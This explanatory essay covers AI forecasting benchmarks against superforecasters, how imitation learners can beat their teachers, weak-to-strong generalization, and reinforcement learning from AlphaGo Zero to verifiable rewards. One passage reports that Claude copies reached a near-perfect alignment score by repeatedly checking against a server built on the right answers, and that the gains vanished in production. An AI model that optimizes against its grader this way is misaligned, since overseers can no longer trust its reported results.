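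*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that forecasters receive 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated statistics. One was whether a long-run measure of expected inflation would be higher a year later. The other half are "market questions" from prediction platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Entrants to the main leaderboard also see the platform's probability for each market question, usually from ten days before the forecasts are due.

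The superforecasters and today's models have answered different questions, so their raw Brier scores aren't comparable. A mediocre forecaster with easy questions could beat an excellent one with hard questions. ForecastBench therefore adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question:

adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − difficulty of the question.

For market questions, the difficulty is the squared error of the market's probability on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose the market's probability for an event is 80% and a forecaster's is 90%. If the event happens, the market's error is 0.04, the forecaster's is 0.01, and the adjusted score is −0.03. On a harder question, the market's probability might be 50% and the forecaster's 60%. If that event happens, the errors are 0.25 and 0.16, and the adjusted score is −0.09. The second forecast has a worse Brier score than the first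 but a better adjusted score, because it improved more on the market.

Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model treats each score on them as the sum of a number for the forecaster and a number for the question's difficulty. It estimates both from the overlapping sets of questions that different entrants have answered. The leaderboard then adds back an average difficulty so that the results look like ordinary Brier scores, and gives dataset and market questions equal weight.

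The adjustment can compare people and models that never answered the same question, but only through a chain of other models. GPT-4.5, the best model in October 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters, so its comparison with them depends on such a chain. Even a small bias in the chain would matter a great deal, because the gap at issue is only about 0.02 points.

### Projecting the date of parity

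In October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the superforecasters had removed about 68% of that error and GPT-4.5 about 60%. The best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year. On a straight line, the remaining time is

(0.101 − 0.081) / 0.016 = 0.020 / 0.016 = 1.25 years.

Counting from October 2025 gives the beginning of 2027, and counting from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025 gives May 2026. Bastani and colleagues fitted a line to the best models' performance over time. It reaches the superforecasters' level in November 2026, with a 95% interval of December 2025 to January 2028.

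An update a few months later barely changed the estimate. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and the best systems' progress over the previous year at 0.015. They again projected parity in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027. They also projected parity in June 2026 for dataset questions and August 2026 for market questions, both earlier than the overall date. This is probably because each of these projections follows whichever model is best at that kind of question, while a system has to do well on both kinds to lead overall.

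These calculations set h to zero. If superforecasters had been improving by 0.004 a year, perhaps by using AI themselves, the gap in October 2025 would have taken 0.020 / 0.012 years, or about 20 months, to close instead of 15. Nobody had retested the panel, so there was no estimate of h.

The measured trend was also partly an artefact of models copying market prices, which gave them good early scores and left them less room to improve. GPT-4.5's answers to market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and it gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions. On a second leaderboard, where models got neither prices nor tools, scores on market questions improved by 0.036 a year, compared with 0.015 on the main one.

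### The claim of parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster panel. A system from the company Cassi ranked first among them, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which the institute said was a first for a named system.

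Saying that the systems were "indistinguishable" from the superforecasters is a weaker claim than saying they were equal. The institute reported how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one it saw if each system were as accurate as the superforecasters. The figure was 41% for Cassi and between 14% and 16% for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries. All are above the conventional 5% threshold, so the data can't rule out equal accuracy, but they can't rule out a modest human lead either. The institute acknowledged that its evidence favoured parity over an AI lead.

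Machines reached parity roughly when the straight-line projection predicted, perhaps a few months early. This is only weak evidence for the projection, because the systems had changed. The institute based its October 2025 projection on its own runs of models, with simple prompts and no access to news. Cassi's system searches for current information, breaks each question into smaller ones, and combines forecasts from several models. Some of the progress after October 2025 came from better methods, which may not keep producing gains at the same pace.

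### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputed the claim within weeks. It has a commercial interest in the answer, as do Cassi and its rivals, which sell forecasts made by machines.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares improving machines with a snapshot of humans from July 2024. It adds that superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in, whereas the panel worked largely alone with little chance to update. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that the panel had too little time for too many questions. By its account, about eight people answered each question, compared with at least 16 in even a basic commercial job.

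The age of the panel matters less than its working conditions. The scores still measure how well those people forecast 2024 events in 2024. Age becomes a problem if superforecasters have improved since, or if the statistical link between old and new questions has changed. The institute acknowledged the second risk and announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but it doesn't seem to have published a result yet.

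The human forecasters' working conditions are a better objection, since a team with time to revise would probably have scored higher. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained instead that the comparison favors the humans, because their score is the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of its members, while the machine's score comes from a single model. That complaint was fair in October 2025, but Cassi's system is itself a kind of crowd. The test shows that a machine with every aid its makers could give it is about as good as an underprepared human group, and Good Judgment is right that its paying clients get better forecasts than that group's.

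The second objection, from a survey participant quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, is that if the institute keeps testing models every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Early results do fluctuate. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. By mid-April, three of them had dropped below the superforecasters.

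Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions and tested whether each of 527 entries had beaten the market price. After a standard correction for running so many tests, 442 entries did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. Without the correction, two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, showed a clear lead, but about two would be expected to do so by chance alone.

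Dominus argues that those two results can be read without the correction because other people had singled out both entries before he ran the tests. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the reference group from the start, but not convincing for Cassi's system. The institute singled that system out because it topped the table, and Dominus tested it partly on the same questions that had put it there. The objection about luck therefore still applies to any claim that Cassi's system beats the humans or the market. It is a weaker objection to the claim of parity, which the Google DeepMind and xAI entries also support.

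Good Judgment's third objection is that a system can score well on market questions by copying the market price. It cites GPT-4.5 and says that nobody has explored whether the newer leaders do the same. The leaders do use prices. Cassi told the institute that its system compares its own forecast with the market's and reconsiders if they differ a lot. This step improved an earlier version's score by nearly 0.01, which was more than half of the gap to the superforecasters at the time.

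Dominus worked out how far pure copying would get an entrant. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has used an index that converts a difficulty-adjusted Brier score s into

index = (1 − √s) × 100,

so that guessing 50% every time gives 50 and perfect foresight gives 100. An entrant who submitted the ten-day-old price from the prompt would have scored about 70.9 in August 2026. One who looked up the price on the due date would have scored about 72.3. The superforecasters stood at 75.6 and Cassi's system at 76.6. Copying can't explain the top scores, although three-quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than someone who simply copied the price in the prompt.

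Weaker entries, however, depend mostly on the market price. When the institute ran its own models on the same questions, their typical index was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is hardly better than guessing. The superforecasters also had the price, and some mentioned it in their explanations. The market half of ForecastBench therefore measures how much a forecaster can add to a good existing forecast. It doesn't test whether a machine could produce such a forecast where no market exists, which matters more to many of Good Judgment's clients.

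Dominus also found that the human baseline moved. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, though their forecasts were two years old and hadn't changed. On their 57 resolved market questions, their average Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a lead of 0.0173. The leaderboard converts that lead into an index by adding the average difficulty of all market questions so far, and this average had risen by more than a third as new questions resolved. A chart of the published index would therefore have wrongly suggested that human skill was falling.

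Those 57 questions are also a small sample. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' lead over the market ran from about 0.002 to 0.035, while the superforecasters and Cassi's system differed by less than 0.005. A new panel could easily reverse the order of those two.

As further evidence that people are still ahead, Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market, and by Good Judgment's account the superforecasters did better than both. They put the probability of the September 2025 cut at 100% beforehand, while the market put it in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve normally sets rates eight times a year, so the test covered fewer than twenty decisions.

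### Tests that measure people again

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids a frozen human baseline by testing people and machines at the same time. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026, ten of its professional forecasters ("Pros") answered 99 questions that AI systems ("bots") were also answering, and the bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. It combined the ten Pros into one team and the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions, into another.

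The head-to-head score between the teams is zero if they do equally well and negative if the Pros do better. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities the two teams gave to what happened. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, since e^(−0.2) is about 0.82.

| Season | Bot team against Pro team |
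|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) is the source of the summer figure. Neither of the 2026 results differs significantly from zero. Individual Pros still did well, but their lead over individual bots shrank. In spring, nine of the ten ranked above every bot, and in summer four did.

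Results from the first four seasons suggested that the bots were falling behind the Pros, but Metaculus notes that the uncertainty was wide enough for the true gap to have been about −15 throughout. It is also possible that both sides were improving, which a head-to-head score, like an Elo rating, can't show. The Pros may use language models too, which *AI forecasting in 2026* gives as a reason simple projections could be wrong. One such projection had bots with a single basic prompt overtaking the Pros around June 2027.

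AI forecasters have advanced faster in open competitions. In the Metaculus Cup of summer 2025, the best-placed bot that *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions came 37th of 551. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) likens such tournaments to exhibition matches, although its author works with one of the competing AI companies. He also says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis, so a human who finishes ahead of the bots may owe part of the result to AI.

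Two differently designed tests both find near-parity between AI and human forecasters on ordinary questions, which makes the result fairly credible, though neither shows a clear AI lead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* goes further, saying AI now equals or beats the best humans on such questions. It makes an exception for conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on these, and the experts interviewed for the article thought top superforecasters were still ahead.

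## How a learner can beat the people it imitates

Language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, yet some now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. This is puzzling if an imitator can be no better than the people it copies.

A system that imitates a person perfectly will do only as well as that person. If a chess system makes each move in every position exactly as often as a particular player would, it will get the same results on average against the same opponents. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), says that developers don't generally expect an imitator to find better solutions than its expert. The usual benefits are that it works faster and can take on larger problems.

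Adding more teachers doesn't by itself let a learner beat the best of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a learner that has unlimited data and gives each answer exactly as often as its teachers did. The learner's expected score is the average of the teachers' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. If three teachers score 50, 60 and 70, the learner's expected score is 60, less than the best teacher's 70. The proof assumes that every teacher is equally likely to have answered each question.

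An imitator can also do far worse than its teacher if the teacher knows something the imitator can't see. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four doors. The first door needs a code and is worth 1 point. The other three open freely, but one is worth 2 points and the other two lose 2 points each, and their positions change every time. A teacher who knows which door is worth 2 points always scores 2. The imitator sees only that the teacher opens each of the three doors equally often, so it picks one at random and averages (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. It would do better to work out the first door's code by trial and error, which the teacher never has any reason to do.

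Something similar can happen with text. A doctor's notes may give a diagnosis without recording everything the doctor saw, so a model trained on them learns to guess. Weihs and colleagues propose that the learner imitate only where it could in principle reproduce the teacher's choice, and learn from rewards everywhere else.

### Outvoting mistakes

A group can be right more often than any of its members if the members make different mistakes. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and each teacher is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. With three teachers, the chance that all are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 11 teachers it is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 about 98%.

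This depends heavily on the mistakes being independent. Suppose instead that all the teachers make the same mistake on 20% of the questions, and that on the rest each is independently right 75% of the time. Each teacher is still right 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6). A vote among 101 of them gets nearly all of the other questions right, but adding more teachers can't raise its overall accuracy above 80%.

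Voting also lowers accuracy on questions with two possible answers when most teachers get them wrong. If three teachers are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time. With many possible answers, voting can still work when most teachers are wrong, because the right answer only has to be more common than any particular wrong one.

A language model can take this kind of vote without anyone designing it to. It gives each possible next word a probability, and the software then draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called the temperature, τ, changes the probabilities, usually by raising each one to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If 60% of the teachers chose A and 40% chose B, a perfect imitator gives A 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. At temperatures close to zero, it nearly always gives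 the majority's answer.

### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess games from a collection of about a billion played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained small language models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text contained the moves and result of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 100 games against the Stockfish engine at each of three weakened settings, and it lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

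At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. (The ratings use Glicko-2, a system similar to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.) Elsewhere, the paper puts the first model closer to 1450, which would still give it an expected score of about 0.93 per game against the best players in its training data. At a temperature of 1, neither model surpassed the players it had learned from, as the proof predicts. The third model never surpassed the 1500-rated players in its training data.

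The lower temperature made a big difference in a small number of positions. It raised Stockfish's estimate of the first model's winning chances from only 37.8% to 39.95% on average, but by more than 5 percentage points in some positions. This fits how weak players tend to lose. They play reasonably for a while and then blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the sensible move is still the most common one.

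According to the theorem behind the experiment, a low enough temperature will beat the best teacher if, and only if, always giving the most probable answer would. Zhang and colleagues also prove two special cases. One teacher is enough if they give the best answer apart from random mistakes. A group of specialists also works, even if each is perfect in one area and guesses everywhere else, as long as the test covers at least two of their areas.

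Varied data matter because a vote can't correct mistakes that everyone makes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but that a 1500-rated player isn't simply a noisy version of a 2000-rated one. In common positions, players' choices did vary less in the data capped at 1500 than in the data with lower caps. This plausibly explains the third model's failure, but three models are too few to establish it. Another possibility is that a small network playing without seeing the board can't get much beyond 1500, whoever it learns from.

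Averaging out mistakes probably helps less when machines learn from the best humans. Strong players blunder less often, and they study the same openings with the same engines, so they are likely to share more of their remaining mistakes. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

### Learning from wrong labels

Random mistakes can also cancel out when a learner sees each example only once and has only one teacher. In interviews, Geoffrey Hinton has given the example of a neural network that learns to read handwritten digits. By his account, the network can learn from a set in which half of the labels are wrong and still misread only about 5% of new digits. It is then much more accurate than the teacher who labelled the set.

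Although each image has only one label, a network tends to treat similar images alike, so their labels act like votes. If someone labels one seven as a four, hundreds of similar sevens with the right label will outweigh the mistake.

Rolnick, Veit, Belongie and Shavit took this much further in *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). For every correctly labelled digit, they added 100 with random labels, and their network still got more than 90% of new digits right. With ten possible labels, about 10 of the 100 random ones are right by chance. So out of every 101 labels for images of a seven, about 11 are "seven" and about 10 are each of the other digits. The right label is only slightly more common than any wrong one, but that is enough if the training set is large. As the proportion of wrong labels rose, the network needed more data.

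The experiments also worked when the wrong labels favoured digits that are easy to confuse, but they would not work if a wrong label became the most common one for some recognisable group of images. For example, if a teacher always labels a seven with a crossbar as a four, the network will learn to do the same, and more of that teacher's labels will make it more certain of the wrong answer.

### Combining what different people know

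In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed up the chess work by studying three ways an imitator can beat its teachers. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could know them beforehand. They then trained a language model on short paragraphs written by simulated experts, each with some true beliefs and some false ones.

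In the first experiment, the experts' false beliefs were random. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% of the facts right. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer, while the rest gave many different wrong ones.

In practice, people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, and then a vote among them gives the wrong answer. A model can still learn the right answer if people who know the subject write most of the text about it. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 70%. If the lawyer wrote 80% of the legal text and the doctor wrote 80% of the medical text, a perfect imitator scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. It beats both of them even at a temperature of 1. The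 cap doesn't apply here because the proof assumed that each teacher was equally likely to answer each question.

In the second experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy. Abreu and colleagues say that this is how a chatbot can be equally competent in cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky. On the internet, however, the people who write most about a subject aren't always the ones who understand it.

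The hardest case is a question that no teacher can answer, although the answer follows from things that different teachers know. One example is the link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder that makes fingers cold and numb. Some medical papers had reported that fish oil made blood less viscous, and others had reported that people with Raynaud's had unusually viscous blood. Hardly anyone had connected these findings when the information scientist Don Swanson did so in 1986. A small clinical trial later found that fish oil helped some patients.

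Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model could make connections of this kind between their invented facts. They gave it 80,000 examples in which a single expert knew both facts, then tested it on questions that needed facts from two different experts. It answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Varying the wording of the training paragraphs raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate step first, it got more than 60% right, because each step was then a fact that one of the experts knew.

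Combining knowledge therefore seems possible but much less reliable than repeating it. The model had learned nearly all the individual facts but still failed at most combinations when it had to answer directly. However, the experiments used small models, and Abreu and colleagues add that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers how far pure prediction of humans could go if the predictor were very good. A user could show it the start of a research project and ask it to predict the results a year later, or ask what an invented team of brilliant researchers would produce. The paper puts the limit, which it calls "max human", at whatever a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. That is far above any individual, so an imitator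 held to this limit could still outperform every living expert. But the predictor would have to infer such a team's work from the work of ordinary teams, and it is unclear how well it could do that.

### Strong students with weak teachers

People may still have to train machines that are better than they are at a task, and human judgments will contain mistakes that the machines could have avoided. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied a version of this problem with a small model in place of the human teacher. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, which is far less capable.

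They compared three scores. The weak score is the small model's own result after training on correct labels. The strong ceiling is the large model's result after the same training. The third score is the large model's result when it learns from the small model's labels, mistakes included. The performance gap recovered is then

PGR = (large model with weak labels − small model) / (strong ceiling − small model).

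Suppose the small model scores 60, the large model scores 75 with weak labels, and the ceiling is 90. The PGR is then 15/30, or 0.5. A student that copied its teacher's mistakes perfectly would have a PGR of zero. Later studies, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), use the same procedure.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. The 2024 survey *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* describes this as a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Burns and colleagues raised the figure to nearly 80% by adding a training term that made GPT-4 more confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. But results were poor at predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and no method worked consistently in every setting.

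GPT-4 probably made these gains because it had already learned much of what it needed from a huge amount of text, so the weak labels mainly had to show it what the task was. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a theoretical account in which the student's error is lower than the teacher's by roughly the amount the two disagree. If the teacher's mean squared error is 0.20 and the student's answers differ from the teacher's by 0.05 on the same scale, the student's error should be about 0.15. The result depends on the student having a good enough internal picture of the task, since a poor student can disagree with its teacher and be wrong.

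The AI company Anthropic later reported a much higher recovery rate in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 with small open models. Copies of Claude, the company's AI model, then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

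There is also reason to discount the 0.97 itself, because the copies of Claude could send their attempts to a server that scored them, and calculating a PGR requires the right answers. Although the student learned from weak labels, the search for the best training method was guided by scores based on those answers. People overseeing a machine that knows more than they do would have no such server. Anthropic says the main difficulty now is designing measures that AI researchers can improve without merely overfitting to them.

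Weak-to-strong training therefore gives the extrapolation limited support. It suggests that a capable machine trained on mediocre human feedback can still perform better than the people who gave it. But in the OpenAI experiments, GPT-4's extra knowledge came largely from text by people who knew much more than GPT-2 did. To surpass all humans this way, a machine would first need to acquire superhuman knowledge from another source.

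### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that would make this a serious obstacle. Their co-author Alexander Lerchner proposed that systems trained mainly on human writing may master and recombine human concepts without being able to form new ones. They call this the abstraction barrier.

AI systems have quickly reached top scores on many tests, but people wrote those tests using concepts they already had. If the hypothesis is right, the trend charts that people commonly extrapolate from such scores measure how fast machines absorb what humans know, and they give no reason to expect the same speed once machines have absorbed it. Machines could still surpass every expert at existing tasks, perhaps mainly because they are faster and remember more.

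Genewein and colleagues illustrate the idea with a thought experiment in which a modern model trains on as much text as today's models do, but the text contains only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

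They are probably right, but that is a demanding test. Humans needed more than two centuries to get from Newton to general relativity, and they made new measurements in that time, including one of a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain. No person with a library of pre-Newtonian books could have done it by thinking alone either. In a fairer test, the model would have to produce only the next concept, instead of several centuries' worth, and could run experiments.

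Genewein and colleagues point out that a machine might propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms very quickly, but experiments to test them would still have to wait for chemical reactions and living organisms. If new concepts have to be checked this way, progress beyond human knowledge could slow to the pace of laboratory science, even if it had run at the pace of computing until then.

This problem affects mathematics less, because a proof doesn't require a laboratory. Genewein and colleagues mention OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and hundreds of machine-written mathematical manuscripts, many of them in a form that software can check. If these results hold up, machines have found mathematics that none of the people they learned from knew. A defender of the abstraction barrier could still accept all of these results, because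 a new theorem may use only old concepts. The hypothesis will remain hard to test until its defenders say what would count as a new concept.

Chess offers a better counterexample. In 2023, Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and looked for ones missing from human games. Four grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts and then got better at solving similar positions. But AlphaZero had no human games to copy, so the result is evidence that a machine can form useful new concepts, not that an imitator can.

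It also casts doubt on the philosophical basis of the hypothesis. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't produce new basic concepts, because only an agent with experiences can connect symbols to physical reality. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends his argument, says its primary target is the claim that AI systems could be conscious. Even if he is right about consciousness, he would need a separate argument for a limit on what machines can do. Grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, though few people think it experienced anything.

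Genewein and colleagues have two replies of their own. One is that developers could have a very large number of systems, each near human level, divide up the work. The group could then surpass any human organisation even if no single system did. This would get around the barrier only if large groups can form concepts that their members can't form alone, as human societies have done over centuries.

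The other reply is to change the training so that systems learn from interaction and rewards instead of mainly from human text. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often use reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as the initial training on text, or more. The abstraction barrier may therefore accurately describe a kind of system that developers are already moving away from.

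## Learning from results instead of teachers

When a system learns by imitation, any difference between its answer and the teacher's counts as an error, even if the system's answer is better. Reinforcement learning scores the result, so a move that no teacher would have chosen earns full credit if it wins. People still choose the task and write the test that scores each attempt.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

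*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that started with the rules and no human games.

The program had a single neural network. For any board position, the network produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the result, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). Its settings were random at first, so the early games were nonsense. Training then repeated a cycle:

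1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, starting with moves the network favours and going deeper where the estimates look good.
2. The search counts how often it tried each move. These counts are usually a better guide than the network's first guess, because they reflect what could happen later. The program chooses its move from them.
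3. When the game ends, the rules give a result z of +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. The training software adjusts the network, so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's counts and its estimates come closer to the results.

The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better moves to learn from.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search tries them 400, 1,000 and 200 times. The new targets are 25%, 62.5% and 12.5%, so the network learns to prefer the second move. If it had estimated the position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training pushes the estimate up. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the quantity that training reduces is

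loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where v is the estimated result, π is the search's share for each move and p is the network's probability for it.

AlphaGo Zero's network also learned its own features from the stones on the board, so it wasn't limited to a hand-written list of features as Samuel's checkers program was.

### Did the human games hold AlphaGo back?

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, as Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported. It had played 4.9 million games against itself and had overtaken the older version after about 36 hours. The older version had learned from human games first, and had taken several months to train. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. These are the ratings DeepMind calculated for the different versions:

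| Version | First learned from | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion, 2015) | Human games | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | Human games | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat Ke Jie, 2017) | Human games | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | Its own games | 5185 |

A lead of 327 Elo points gives an expected score of 0.87 per game, close to the 89 games out of 100 that AlphaGo Zero won against Master.

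DeepMind also trained the same kind of network only to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted those moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within a day.

Master and AlphaGo Zero both went far beyond human level because they learned from results. Master started from human games and still won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in early 2017. Leaving out the human games can explain at most AlphaGo Zero's 327-point rating lead over Master, and perhaps not all of it, since Master also used some hand-designed features.

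AlphaZero, a more general version, applied the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It overtook the Stockfish chess engine after about four hours of training. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew 839, for a score of 0.57 per game. That is equivalent to a lead of about 52 rating points, or little more than a year of normal progress in computer chess. Although the training was short, it took a lot of computing power, because AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games.

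A program that learns from its own games also learns nothing about situations that never arise in them. This is why the encircling trick that Pelrine used worked against KataGo, which had learned mainly by playing itself.

### Rewarding language models for answers that pass

A language model can't start from nothing as AlphaGo Zero did, because random text would almost never contain the solution to an equation. So developers first train the model on human text, then give it problems whose answers a program can check. The reward is 1 if the final number matches the answer key or the code passes its tests, and 0 if not. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

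In the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek made popular, the model writes several answers to the same problem. The software compares each answer's reward with the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

It then adjusts the model to make the words in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the words in the other answers less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58.

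If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the average. No answer is better than the others, and the model learns nothing from the problem. (The same happens if all eight are right.) With a chance p of success on each attempt, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)⁸:

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups with at least one success |
|---|---|
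| 1 in 4 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% |

In the last row, the model would need about 125,000 groups, or a million answers, to get one success to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero didn't have this problem, because it always faced an opponent of about its own strength. Every game had a winner, and the opponent improved whenever the program did. A set of mathematics problems doesn't get harder as the model improves, so developers have to keep finding problems that the model solves only some of the time.

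DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025, showed how much the method can achieve without human examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a demanding American school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. But the model could already solve these problems about one time in six, so the result doesn't show whether it learned to do anything new.

### New ability, or the same ability more often?

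Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them many attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original "base" models did better with many.

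Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5% of the time, for an average of 17.5%. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second, so its average rises to 45%. But in 100 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both (its chance of missing the second is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%), while the trained model will solve only the first.

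Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning. They concluded that this training makes existing abilities more reliable and that the base model limits what the training can achieve. Training a model on the output of a stronger one did add new ways of reasoning. The opposite happened in Go, where the program that learned from results surpassed those that learned by imitation.

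Critics replied that a model can score well on pass@k by luck when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and checked the base models' solutions to some of the hardest problems by hand. For most of these problems, at least one solution was valid. Wen and colleagues later counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and found the trained model ahead of the base model at every k up to 1,024 on two years of AIME problems. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, and it could have made mistakes.

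The other main reply was that the training had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and code. On some puzzles, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed in every attempt. The largest gains came on tasks where the original had been weakest. But on some mathematics problems where the model had started strong, training narrowed the range of problems it could solve, as Yue and colleagues had described.

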